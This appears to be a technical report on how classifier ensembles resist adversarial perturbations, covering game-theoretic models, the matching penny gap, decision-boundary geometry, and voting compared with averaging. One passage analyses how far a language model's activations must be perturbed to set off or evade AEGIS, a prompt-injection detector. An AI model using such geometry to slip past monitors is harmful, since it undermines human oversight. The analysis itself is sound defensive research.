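# Robustness of classifier ensembles to adversarial perturbations: game-theoretic and decision-boundary analyses

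## Classifiers, perturbation budgets and the game of matching pennies

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, and somebody who knows the network can make it return a wrong label by altering a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference. A small change chosen for that purpose is called an adversarial perturbation. One defence is to use an ensemble, which is a set of classifiers (its members) for the same task, in the hope that a change that fools one member will not fool the rest. Whether this works depends on where the members make mistakes and how the defender turns their outputs into one label. Much of the theory models this as a game between an attacker and a defender, and in a case that favours the defender, it is matching pennies, an old game played with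 two coins.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared image classifiers and found that nearly every model without special preparation fell below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The main remedy so far is adversarial training, training a network on inputs perturbed to fool it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. It labelled 87.3% of the untouched test images correctly, but only 45.8% of the attacked ones. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% under AutoAttack after a training run of more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The best classifiers get close to 100% on the same images without an attack.

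### How large a change the attacker may make

If attackers could change an image without limit, they could replace a picture of a horse with a picture of a ship, and a new label would then be correct. Researchers therefore limit the size of the change to a perturbation budget, ε, measured in a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

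For a digital image, the numbers are the red, green and blue brightness values of each pixel, which run from 0 to 255 and are usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The standard budget is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets the attacker change every brightness value at once, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses this budget for CIFAR-10 and half of it (4/255) for the larger photographs of ImageNet. It also has a separate CIFAR-10 task with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

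The two norms allow quite different changes, so a robustness figure means very little without its norm and ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 values in all. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Using the whole ℓ2 budget on a single value changes it by half its range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits.

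The budget is also supposed to be small enough to preserve the true label, and at 8/255 it mostly is. Bartoldson and colleagues showed attacked CIFAR-10 images to people in a small study and estimated that roughly one in ten no longer matched its original label, so human accuracy levels off near 90% too. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that perturbations of this size are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. Both objections are fair, but they concern the specific value 8/255, and the definitions that follow work for any ε.

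### Where a classifier errs, and how often

The decision boundary of a classifier is the surface in input space on which its predicted label changes. The attacker can move an input x to any point in a ball of radius ε around it, which is round in ℓ2 and a box with sides of length 2ε in ℓ∞. If the classifier labels x correctly, the attacker can succeed only if the boundary crosses this ball, leaving part of it on the wrong side. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points that a straight line separates perfectly, although the line crosses some of the squares drawn around the points. A boundary that separates the classes without crossing any square has to bend much more.

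The vulnerability region of a member fᵢ at an input x with true label y is the part of the ε-ball around x that fᵢ misclassifies, that is, the set of points x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y. Members have a shared vulnerability at x when their regions overlap, since a perturbation that lands in the overlap fools all of them.

Adversarial risk is the expected error when the attacker does the worst possible thing to every input:

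R(f) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

Here E is the average over inputs and their labels, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if not. The attacker can choose δ = 0, so an input that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation also counts as an error. With ε = 0, the formula gives the ordinary error rate. Robust accuracy is 1 − R(f).

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known) even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers run attacks and count the inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. Because an attack can miss a perturbation that exists, this count gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack will make a weak classifier look more robust than it is.

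### Deterministic and randomised ensembles

A deterministic ensemble combines its members' outputs by a fixed rule, such as taking a majority vote or picking the label with the highest total score across members, so the same input always gets the same label. The ensemble is therefore itself a single classifier with its own decision boundary and vulnerability region, and R(f) applies to it unchanged.

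A randomised ensemble, also known as a mixture of classifiers, draws one member at random for each prediction and returns that member's label. Member i is drawn with probability αᵢ, and these probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) defines the draw as independent of the input. A randomised ensemble needs less computation than a deterministic one because it runs one network per prediction instead of all of them. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) also note that a majority vote discards the minority's votes, while under random drawing every member contributes in proportion to its probability, whatever the others output.

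The adversarial risk of a randomised ensemble, in the form that Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work with, is

R(α) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σᵢ αᵢ · 1{fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

For a given δ, the sum is the probability that the ensemble draws a member that errs at x + δ. The attacker picks the δ that maximizes this probability. Because the maximum is outside the sum, the attacker must use one perturbation against all the members. An attacker who saw the draw first could choose δ for the drawn member. The maximum would then be inside the sum, and the risk would be the weighted average of the members' separate risks. This average is never below the lowest of those risks, so the defender would do at least as well using only the member with the lowest risk.

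### The coin game

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal the coins together. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player gains what the other loses. A pure strategy is a single move, such as "heads", and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over moves. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

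Matching pennies has no pure-strategy equilibrium, because the losing player could always win by turning the coin over. If both players toss their coins fairly, each wins half the time and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. An opponent can exploit any bias. If one player shows heads with probability 1/2 + t, where t > 0, an opponent who wants a match can win with probability 1/2 + t by always showing heads.

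Pinot and colleagues model attack and defence as a zero-sum game. The defender chooses a classifier, the attacker chooses a perturbation within the budget for every input, and the error rate is the attacker's gain and the defender's loss. This game describes a classifier already in use. During training, the usual gradient methods cannot handle an error count that jumps between 0 and 1, so practitioners train on a smoother substitute. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that this substitution is a flaw in adversarial training as usually practised. It argues that the two players must optimise different objectives during training to keep guarantees about actual errors, which makes the training game non-zero-sum.

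### Two classifiers and two perturbations

Suppose two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, both label an input x correctly. Within the budget, the perturbation δ₁ fools only f₁, δ₂ fools only f₂, and no perturbation fools both. The entries below are the attacker's payoffs, 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label.

| | Attacker plays δ₁ | Attacker plays δ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Defender uses f₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Defender uses f₂ | 0 | 1 |

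*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is matching pennies, with the attacker as the player who wants a match. Unlike in the coin game, the attacker moves second, after studying the classifier, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. If the defender settles on f₁, the attacker plays δ₁, and if the defender settles on f₂, the attacker plays δ₂. The attacker wins with certainty in both cases, so either fixed choice has a risk of 1 at this input.

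Suppose the defender draws f₁ with probability α and f₂ with probability 1 − α. The attacker succeeds with probability α by playing δ₁ and 1 − α by playing δ₂, and so chooses the perturbation with the higher probability. Setting α = 1/2 makes the two probabilities equal and lowers the risk from 1 to 1/2. No other α does better, because an attacker who chooses δ₁ or δ₂ with equal probability fools either classifier half the time. If each of M members can be fooled, but no perturbation fools more than one, a uniform draw lowers the risk to 1/M.

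An input is in a matching-pennies configuration when each of several classifiers in the ensemble has a perturbation within the budget that fools it, but no single perturbation within the budget fools them all. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use the matching penny gap to measure how much picking a classifier at random reduces adversarial error at such an input.

In the table, the defender can choose only f₁ or f₂. A deterministic ensemble of the two would add a row whose entries depend on how the combining rule resolves their disagreement at x + δ₁ and x + δ₂. If the correct member has the higher confidence at both points, and no other point in the ball makes the ensemble misclassify, that row is all zeros.

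### A perturbation that fools both

Suppose the vulnerability regions do overlap, and the attacker has a third option, δ₃, in the overlap.

| | Attacker plays δ₁ | Attacker plays δ₂ | Attacker plays δ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender uses f₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Defender uses f₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The risk at this input is now the largest of α, 1 − α and 1, which is 1 for every α, so drawing a classifier at random no longer helps. The attacker no longer needs to know the probabilities, since δ₃ succeeds whatever they are. The risk is the same however small the overlap is, though a small overlap may be harder to find. With three or more members, there are intermediate cases. For example, if some perturbation fools two of three members and none fools all three, a uniform draw has a risk of 2/3.

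Dbouk and Shanbhag show that with two classifiers every input belongs to one of five types, which gives the risk of the whole ensemble in one line:

R(α) = p₁ · max(α₁, α₂) + p₂ + p₃ · α₁ + p₄ · α₂

A share p₁ of inputs is in a matching-pennies configuration. At a share p₂, some perturbation fools both members; at p₃, the attacker can fool only f₁, and at p₄, only f₂. Inputs at which the attacker can fool neither member add nothing to the risk. Drawing a member at random gives a lower risk than the plain average of the two members' risks only because of the inputs in p₁.

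*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which both tables appear. Inputs are points on a line, and the attacker can move each by at most 1. Half of the data are at 0 with the label −1. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at +1, all with the label +1. Classifier f₁ computes the score −x − 1/2, classifier f₂ computes x − 1/2, and each predicts the sign of its score. Without an attack, each misclassifies one of the outer points, for a risk of 1/4. Under attack, each has a risk of 1. For example, f₁ misclassifies the point at 0 when the attacker moves it to −1, the point at −1 when the attacker moves it to 0, and the point at +1 even without an attack.

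Choosing between f₁ and f₂ with equal probability lowers the adversarial risk to 3/4. The reduction comes entirely from the point at 0, which holds half the data. A push to the left fools f₁ there and a push to the right fools f₂, but no push fools both, so the risk at that point is 1/2. At the outer points, which hold the other half, a push to 0 fools both classifiers and the risk is 1. The attacker also has reason to randomise. If the attacker always pushes the point at 0 to the right, a defender who knows this can switch to f₁ and lower the overall risk to 1/2. If the attacker tosses a coin for the direction, the overall risk is 3/4 whichever classifier the defender uses.

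The deterministic ensemble of f₁ and f₂ is a fixed classifier that beats the fair draw under attack. The two members' scores sum to −1 everywhere, so the ensemble always predicts −1. It errs only on the outer points, with or without an attack, so its risk is 1/2 in both cases. On clean data, this is twice the error rate of either member.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what the attacker knows and may do. In the usual model for this subject, which Gnecco Heredia and colleagues spell out, the attacker has complete access to the classifier, including its architecture, weights, gradients and any preprocessing, and can make unlimited trial queries. For a randomised ensemble, the attacker also knows every member and its probability αᵢ, but cannot predict or influence which member is drawn. If the defender's random number generator were predictable, randomising would give no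 benefit.

Randomness also makes robustness harder to measure. Croce and colleagues left randomised classifiers off their leaderboard for two reasons. Their predicted label for the same input can vary from run to run, which changes the definition of robust accuracy. The noise also makes standard attacks much less effective without necessarily making the classifier more robust.

The formula for R(α) also applies to a single prediction. In the game with two perturbations, if an attacker can submit x + δ₁ repeatedly against a fair draw, all n attempts fail with probability (1/2)ⁿ, so at least one of five attempts succeeds about 97% of the time. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers study attackers with repeated attempts, but they analyze the expected error per prediction. A risk of 1/2 is a real gain where every prediction counts separately, but it helps much less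 in a malware filter, which an attacker needs to get past only once.

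## How decision boundaries and the budget decide whether one perturbation fools several members

An input is in a matching-pennies configuration only for certain budgets, which depend on the distance and direction from the input to each member's decision boundary. Two linear members are enough to show this. A linear member takes a weighted sum of the input's values, adds a constant, and picks its label by the sign of the result, so its decision boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. The derivation and worked examples that follow were calculated for this report rather than taken from published results, except where the text names a source.

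### Two linear members under ℓ2

Suppose f₁ and f₂ both label x correctly and their boundaries lie at distances r₁ ≥ r₂ from x. Let n₁ and n₂ be the unit normals pointing from x toward each boundary, and let θ be the angle between them. A perturbation δ fools fᵢ if it moves the input at least rᵢ in the direction nᵢ, that is, if nᵢ·δ ≥ rᵢ. This counts a point exactly on a boundary as an error, which keeps the formulas short. Each member's vulnerability region is then the part of the ε-ball that lies beyond its boundary.

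The smallest perturbation that fools f₁ goes straight to its boundary and has length r₁. It also moves the input a distance r₁cosθ towards the boundary of f₂. If r₂ ≤ r₁cosθ, it reaches that boundary too, so the smallest perturbation that fools both members has length r₁, since no shorter one fools f₁.

If r₂ > r₁cosθ, neither straight step crosses both boundaries, and the shortest perturbation that does so ends at the point P where they meet. (In more than two dimensions, P is the nearest such point.) The lines from x to the two boundaries meet them at right angles, so x, P and the two nearest boundary points all lie on a circle whose diameter runs from x to P. The segment between the two nearest boundary points is a chord of this circle. By the law of cosines, its length is √(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂cosθ), and because it spans the angle θ at x, it also equals the diameter times sinθ. The diameter,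 which is the joint length d that the attacker needs, is therefore

d = √(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂cosθ) / sinθ

When both distances equal r, this simplifies to d = r / cos(θ/2).

A matching-pennies configuration exists exactly when r₁ ≤ ε < d. Below r₁ the attacker cannot fool f₁ at all, and from d upwards a single perturbation fools both. With r₁ = r₂ = 1, the window looks like this:

| Angle between normals | Joint length d | Budgets that give matching pennies |
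|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | none |
| 90° | 1.41 | from 1 up to 1.41 |
| 120° | 2 | from 1 up to 2 |
| 180° | no such perturbation | 1 and above |

The two boundaries coincide at 0° and are parallel with x between them at 180°, as they are for the point at 0 in Meunier and colleagues' example. At 180°, no single perturbation can fool both members, however large the budget. The joint length grows slowly at first and is only 1.15 at 60°, so an attacker may need a perturbation just 15% larger to fool both members even when their boundaries face noticeably different ways.

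In the 90° row, the attacker can fool neither member at ε = 0.9, so the risk at this input is 0 whatever the defender does. At ε = 1.2 the attacker can fool either member but not both with one perturbation, so either fixed choice has a risk of 1 and a fair draw between them has a risk of 1/2. At ε = 1.5 one perturbation fools both, so the draw is no better than a fixed choice. Randomising helps only at intermediate budgets, so a gain measured at one budget is little evidence of the gain at another.

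The band of budgets at which the attacker can fool either member, but not both at once, is narrower when one member is easier to fool than the other. Suppose r₁ = 1 but r₂ = 0.5. For budgets from 0.5 up to 1, the attacker can fool only f₂, so the defender should use f₁. The band still starts at 1, but at an angle of 90° it now ends at 1.12 instead of 1.41, and at angles of 60° or less there is no band.

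Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) use a similar set-up in *Lattice Climber Attack* to test attacks at angles from 0° to 180°. They find the best achievable error by checking whether the two boundaries cross inside the ε-ball. This check is correct when the input is equally far from both boundaries, but it can miss a shared vulnerability when the distances differ. For example, with r₁ = 1, r₂ = 0.5 and θ = 10°, the boundaries cross almost 3 units from the input, yet a perturbation of length 1 fools both members.

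If two members' directions were random, the angle between them in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would nearly always be within about 3° of a right angle, giving a joint length of roughly 1.41r. But the members are trained for the same task, so their directions are not random. Dbouk and Shanbhag consider it very difficult to obtain a large share of matching-pennies inputs in practice, because perturbations transfer between members.

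### The same pair under ℓ∞

Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can change every input value by the full budget, so the smallest perturbation that fools a linear member raises each value with a positive weight and lowers each value with a negative one, or does the reverse. In the general formula behind the attack in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, the distance to a linear boundary is the absolute value of the member's score at x divided by a norm of its weights. That norm is the ordinary length of the weight vector for an ℓ2 budget and the sum of the weights' absolute values for an ℓ∞ budget.

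The angle between the normals of two members' decision boundaries does not by itself determine the size of the smallest perturbation that fools both, because the norm also matters. Suppose an input has two pixels, and f₁ errs once the first rises by 1, while f₂ errs once the second rises by 1. The normals are at right angles, so under ℓ2 the attacker needs a budget of about 1.41 to fool both. Under ℓ∞, raising both pixels by 1 uses the same budget as raising one, so any budget that can fool one member can fool both.

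Suppose the pair is rotated by 45°, so that f₁ errs once the two changes add up to 1, and f₂ errs once the first change minus the second reaches 1. The normals are still at right angles, and the attacker can fool either member alone by changing both pixels by 1/2. To fool both at once, the attacker must meet both conditions, and adding them shows that the first pixel must rise by at least 1. The joint distance is twice the single distance, so the window between them is wider than under ℓ2, where the ratio is 1.41.

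Whether there is a window of budgets that can fool either member alone but not both together depends on the signs of their weights, measured in the direction of an error. If the two members' weights never have opposite signs, the same perturbation is the best attack on both and no window exists, even if the normals are far apart. Now suppose that all the weights are equally large, both boundaries lie at distance r, and the members agree in sign on a share s of the input values. On the remaining values, any change that moves one member towards an error moves the other away from it by the same amount, so the attacker makes progress against both only on the share s. The joint length, meaning the size of the smallest perturbation that fools both, is therefore r/s. If both boundaries lie 6/255 away and the members agree on three quarters of the values, the joint length is 8/255, the standard CIFAR-10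 budget. Choosing between the members with equal probability would then help the defender at this input against a budget of 7/255, but not 8/255.

### Curved boundaries

The boundaries of a neural network are not flat, so the formula for the ε at which the window closes no longer holds. The window still opens at the larger of the two distances. Once it closes, it stays closed, because a larger ball contains every smaller one, and a perturbation that fools both members at one ε is still available at any larger ε.

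One way to see by how much, under ℓ2, is to replace each curved boundary with the flat one that touches it at the point nearest x. Let d be the joint length for these flat boundaries. If the set of points that each member mislabels is convex (it contains the straight segment between any two of its points), that set lies entirely beyond the member's flat boundary, so the true joint length is at least d. If instead the set of correctly labelled points around x is convex for both members, each member's errors start no later than its flat boundary in every direction, so the true joint length is at most d. Training a network does not ensure that either set is convex.

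A network may also err in several separate regions, and a perturbation that fools two members may have to reach a region that isn't the nearest one for each of them. Suppose x is at 0 on a line, f₁ errs to the left of −1 and to the right of 1.5, and f₂ errs to the right of 1. Moving x slightly more than 1.5 to the right fools both members. Considering only the nearest boundaries, which lie in opposite directions, would lead to the wrong conclusion that no single perturbation fools both at any budget.

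### Three members, and errors that come in pairs

With more than two members, the risk depends on which members share a vulnerability, not just on whether a shared one exists. For each input, Dbouk and Shanbhag list every group of members that a single perturbation can fool together, which gives at most 2ᴹ groups for M members. Each group has some probability of containing a randomly drawn member, and the risk of a random draw at that input is the highest of these probabilities.

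If three linear members in the plane each have a decision boundary at distance 1 from the input, with normals 120° apart, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can fool any one of them when ε ≥ 1 and any two when ε ≥ 2. No perturbation can fool all three, because the normals sum to zero, so a step towards two of the boundaries moves away from the third. Choosing a member uniformly at random therefore gives a risk of 1/3 for 1 ≤ ε < 2 and 2/3 for ε ≥ 2.

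Dbouk and Shanbhag give the literature's main list of these cases in a proof about the best probabilities for drawing each of three members. They write the risk as a sum over twelve configurations and present the list as complete. It omits inputs at which every pair of members shares a vulnerability but all three do not, along with several other cases, such as two members with a shared vulnerability and a third that the attacker cannot fool. Their result still holds because it requires only that each term be linear in the probabilities over certain regions, and the missing terms are linear there too.

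### When a majority vote is safe

To fool an ensemble that votes, an attacker only has to flip enough members to change the outcome. Let k be that number, so k = 2 for a majority vote among three members and k = 3 among five. A perturbation shorter than the k-th smallest distance from the input to a member's decision boundary crosses at most k − 1 boundaries, so it cannot change the outcome. This holds in any norm, whatever the shapes of the boundaries or the angles between them.

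Researchers use the rule to prove robustness. A certified radius is a distance within which a classifier's label provably cannot change. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) takes a weighted vote among ensembles of decision stumps, which are rules that compare one input value with a threshold. The method sorts the members' certified radii from largest to smallest and goes down the list until the members covered hold more than half of the total weight. The last radius reached is a certified radius for the vote. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) proves that certifying a weighted vote from its members' certificates can be sound, meaning that correct member certificates never lead to a false one for the ensemble. This holds if all votes count, including those of members without a certificate, and the ensemble receives a certificate only if the winning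 label provably cannot change within ε.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about AEGIS, a system for detecting instructions that an attacker has hidden in material a language model reads, such as a web page. AEGIS applies a linear test to the model's internal activations at each of several layers. In one of its two modes, it raises an alarm when at least Γ of these tests are positive. Chen, Yin and colleagues state that the size of the smallest perturbation of the activations that makes a harmless input set off the alarm is "exactly determined" by the Γ-th smallest of the distances to the layers' decision boundaries.

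Chen and colleagues' proof shows only that perturbations shorter than the claimed value are safe. The value is exact only if some perturbation of that length also flips Γ layers at once, and often none does. With two layers at distance 1 and Γ = 2, the claimed value is 1. The true value is 1.41 if the layers' normals are at right angles, and if the normals point in opposite directions, no perturbation sets off the alarm. Chen and colleagues introduce the analysis as a lower bound and remark that flipping several layers together is geometrically constrained, which is consistent with a lower bound but not with an exact value. For linear members under ℓ2, the k-th smallest distance is exact only when the shortest step to a boundary at that distance also crosses enough of the other boundaries to change the outcome.

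A majority vote can do worse than each of its members. Suppose that one perturbation fools members 1 and 2 on a tenth of the data, members 1 and 3 on another tenth, and members 2 and 3 on a third tenth, and that the attacker can fool no member elsewhere. Each member then has an adversarial risk of 20%. The vote fails on all three tenths, so its risk is 30%, while picking one member uniformly at random has a risk of two thirds of 30%, or 20%. A majority vote errs only where at least half of its members err, so its risk is never more than twice that of a random pick.

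### Averaging compared with voting and drawing

When the members are linear, averaging their scores gives another linear classifier. Suppose two members have weight vectors of equal length separated by an angle θ, and the input lies at distance r from each member's boundary. The input then lies at distance r / cos(θ/2) from the average's boundary, which is also the length of the shortest perturbation that fools both members. If the attacker's budget is between r and r / cos(θ/2), no perturbation within it fools the average, but one can fool a single member, so a classifier that picks either member with equal probability is wrong half the time.

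The next table gives the adversarial risk at one input for three linear members. Each member's decision boundary is at distance 1 from the input, and the three boundaries have mutually orthogonal normals. The members' scores have the same scale, and the budget is measured in ℓ2.

| Budget ε | One fixed member | Fair draw | Majority vote | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
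| from 1 up to 1.41 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| from 1.41 up to 1.73 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.73 and above | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging performs best here, but only because the members' scores have the same scale. Multiplying one member's scores by 10 leaves its labels unchanged, so the draw and the vote do not change. The average, however, then depends almost entirely on that member, and the average's safe distance drops from 1.73 to 1.19. Averaging can also look robust when the members' weights cancel, as in Meunier and colleagues' example, but only because the ensemble then returns the same label for every input.

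Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that an ensemble that chooses one member at random never has a higher adversarial risk than its worst member, a guarantee that averaging lacks. The attacker must use one perturbation against all the members, so the ensemble's risk is at most the weighted average of their separate risks, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

An example with two linear members in the plane shows that averaged scores have no such guarantee. Member f₁ computes x₁ + x₂, member f₂ computes x₁ − x₂, and a score of at least 0 means label 1. The data are the points (−1, 2), with probability p, and (−1, −2), with probability 1 − p, and both have label 1. At the first point, f₁ scores 1 and is right, while f₂ scores −3 and is wrong. At the second point the scores are swapped, so f₂ is right and f₁ is wrong. For any ℓ2 budget below 1/√2, the attacker cannot change the correct answers, so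 the adversarial risks of f₁ and f₂ are 1 − p and p. The two scores add up to −2 at both points, so the averaged ensemble is always wrong and has a risk of 1, whereas choosing one member at random with equal probability gives a risk of 1/2.

In this example, the average is already wrong on the unperturbed points because the mistaken member is three times as confident as the correct one. Averaging probabilities instead of scores does not help. With the usual softmax conversion, the correct member gives label 1 a probability of 0.88 and the mistaken member gives it less than 0.01. The average is 0.44, so the ensemble still picks the wrong label.

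The same thing can happen when all the errors come from an attack. Suppose two members label all the data correctly without an attack, but an attacker can fool f₁ on one tenth of the data and f₂ on a different tenth. Each member then has an adversarial risk of 10%. Averaging the members' outputs gives a risk of 20% if the fooled member is always more confident than the other, and 0% if the correct member is. Picking one member at random with equal probability gives a risk of 10% in both cases, because it picks the fooled member half the time on each tenth. Dbouk and Shanbhag caution that the missing guarantee does not make deterministic ensembles inherently more vulnerable.

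## How much a random draw can gain

The adversarial risk of a random draw is at most the average of its members' risks. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove an exact equation for how far the risk falls below that average. The equation holds for any members, data and perturbation budget.

### The matching penny gap

Take one input x and an ensemble that draws member i with probability αᵢ. Let v(x) be the total probability of the members that the attacker can fool at x, using a different perturbation for each if necessary. Let s(x) be the largest total probability of members that a single perturbation can fool. The matching penny gap is the difference between them:

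π(x) = v(x) − s(x)

For example, suppose an ensemble draws each of five members with probability 0.2. If the attacker can fool four of them individually, but at most three with the same perturbation, then v(x) = 0.8, s(x) = 0.6 and the gap is 0.2. The gap is zero when one perturbation fools every vulnerable member, including when only one member is vulnerable. With an even draw between two members, the gap is 1/2 at inputs in a matching-pennies configuration and zero everywhere else.

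A larger budget can raise v(x) and s(x), so the gap can grow or shrink. For the previous section's three linear members with normals 120° apart, an even draw has a gap of 0 for budgets below 1, 2/3 for budgets from 1 up to but not including 2, and 1/3 for budgets of 2 or more.

To get from the gap at one input to the risk over all the data, note that a member's adversarial risk R(fᵢ) is the share of inputs at which the attacker can fool it. Multiplying each share by αᵢ and adding them up gives the members' average risk. This sum is also the average of v(x), because every input contributes αᵢ for each member that the attacker can fool there. The risk of the random draw is the average of s(x), because at each input the attacker picks the perturbation that fools the largest total probability of members. Subtracting one from the other gives the theorem:

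R(α) = Σᵢ αᵢ R(fᵢ) − E[π(x)]

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove this for infinitely many classifiers. The sum then becomes an integral, and s(x) becomes a limit that the attacker may be able to approach but not reach.

If the attacker has no budget, x is the only available point, so v(x) and s(x) are equal and the gap is zero. The error rate of the random draw then equals the average error rate of its members. This is consistent with a result of Meunier and colleagues, who show that randomising does not lower the best achievable risk when there is no attacker.

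### Beating the best single member

A defender who can use the best member alone has little reason to care about the average. Let R* be the lowest adversarial risk of any single classifier available to the defender. Putting the theorem into the inequality R(α) < R* and rearranging gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient:

E[π(x)] > Σᵢ αᵢ R(fᵢ) − R*

The right-hand side is how much worse the average member is than the best one. Pinot and colleagues had already observed that mixing two classifiers has two opposite effects on adversarial risk, which appear here as separate terms. A weaker member raises the average risk, so including it helps only if it raises the expected gap by more.

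If all the classifiers are equally robust, the right-hand side is zero. Drawing at random then cannot increase the risk, and it lowers the risk if the gap is positive on any share of the data. If the risk of f₂ is higher than that of f₁ by δ, choosing between them with equal probability improves on f₁ only if the expected gap is above δ/2.

*Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) contains a similar result for min-max problems in general, in which an adversary knows the algorithm but not its random numbers and chooses the hardest inputs. If several functions are all optimal and no input is adversarial to all of them, a random choice among them has a strictly lower loss than any deterministic model. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the functions are all optimal, because the random choice then never picks a weaker one.

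### Two lines that do better together

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four points in the plane, an ℓ2 budget of 1 and two linear classifiers. Half of the data are at (0, 1) and a sixth at each of the other three points. The next table shows whether each classifier withstands the attack, and the risk when one of the two is drawn with equal probability.

| Point | Label | Share of data | f₁ | f₂ | Risk of the even draw |
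|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | +1 | 1/2 | correct | correct | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | −1 | 1/6 | correct | wrong | 1/2 |
| (2.7, 1.1) | −1 | 1/6 | wrong | correct | 1/2 |
| (0, −2) | −1 | 1/6 | wrong | wrong | 1/2 |

Each classifier fails on two sixths of the data, so its risk is 1/3. The even draw fails half the time on three sixths of the data, so its risk is 1/4. The whole improvement comes from the point at (0, −2), where the attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once. The gap there is 1/2, and the point holds a sixth of the data, so the expected gap is 1/12, the difference between 1/3 and 1/4.

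The draw also beats every other linear classifier. Suppose a classifier has the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, with weights scaled to length 1. It withstands the attack at a point only if the score has the right sign and is more than 1 away from zero. At three of the points, this requires:

- at (0, 1): w₂ + b > 1
- at (0, −2): 2w₂ − b > 1
- at (−2.7, 1.1): 2.7w₁ − 1.1w₂ − b > 1

Adding the conditions for (0, 1) and (0, −2) gives w₂ > 2/3. Adding those for (0, 1) and (−2.7, 1.1) gives 2.7w₁ − 0.1w₂ > 2, so w₁ > 0.765. The squares of the weights would then add up to more than 1.03, but they must add up to 1. No linear classifier can therefore be robust at all three points, and by symmetry the same holds with (2.7, 1.1) in place of (−2.7, 1.1). A linear classifier also can't be robust at (0, 1) and both outer points, because the outer points lie on either side of (0, 1) and slightly higher. A classifier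 that isn't robust at (0, 1) has a risk of at least 1/2. The lowest risk a linear classifier can achieve is 1/3, by being robust at (0, 1) and one other point.

The gain in this example disappears if the budget is 5% larger. Moving (0, −2) straight up by 1.05 brings it to the boundaries of both classifiers, so a single perturbation can then fool both. The expected gap drops to zero, and the even draw has a risk of 1/3, the same as either classifier alone.

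### From a risk of 1 to a risk of 0

Their most extreme example has a single data point, at the origin, with the label 1. The classifiers are all the linear ones whose decision boundary just touches the ε-ball around that point, one for each direction. The attacker can fool any one of them, but only by moving the point exactly to where that classifier's boundary touches the ball. Each classifier therefore has a risk of 1.

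No two boundaries touch the ball at the same point, so each perturbation fools at most one of the infinitely many classifiers. If the defender draws a direction uniformly at random, the probability of drawing the fooled classifier is zero. In the notation above, v(x) = 1 and s(x) = 0, so the gap is 1 and the risk of the draw is 0.

This shows that a good mixture can consist of very bad classifiers. However, the example depends on the attacker having exactly the budget ε. In the plane, a perturbation 1% longer than ε would fool about 4.5% of the classifiers at once, and one 10% longer would fool about 14%. The comparison also covers only the single classifiers in the set, which excludes the classifier that labels everything 1. That classifier would have a risk of 0 here without any randomness.

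### Parallel boundaries

At the opposite extreme, the gap is always zero. This happens when each classifier assigns label 1 to all points within some distance r of an arbitrary shared region of input space, with a different r for each classifier. The decision boundaries are then parallel, like contour lines around a hill.

If an input has label 0, the attacker fools a classifier by moving the input into the region where that classifier predicts 1. The regions are nested, so a perturbation that moves the input into the smallest region reachable within the budget also puts it inside all the larger ones. If the input has label 1, the attacker has to move it out of the regions, and a perturbation that leaves the largest region it can escape also leaves all the smaller ones. In both cases, one perturbation fools every member that the attacker can fool. The risk of the random draw is therefore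 exactly the average risk of its members, which is never lower than the risk of the best member.

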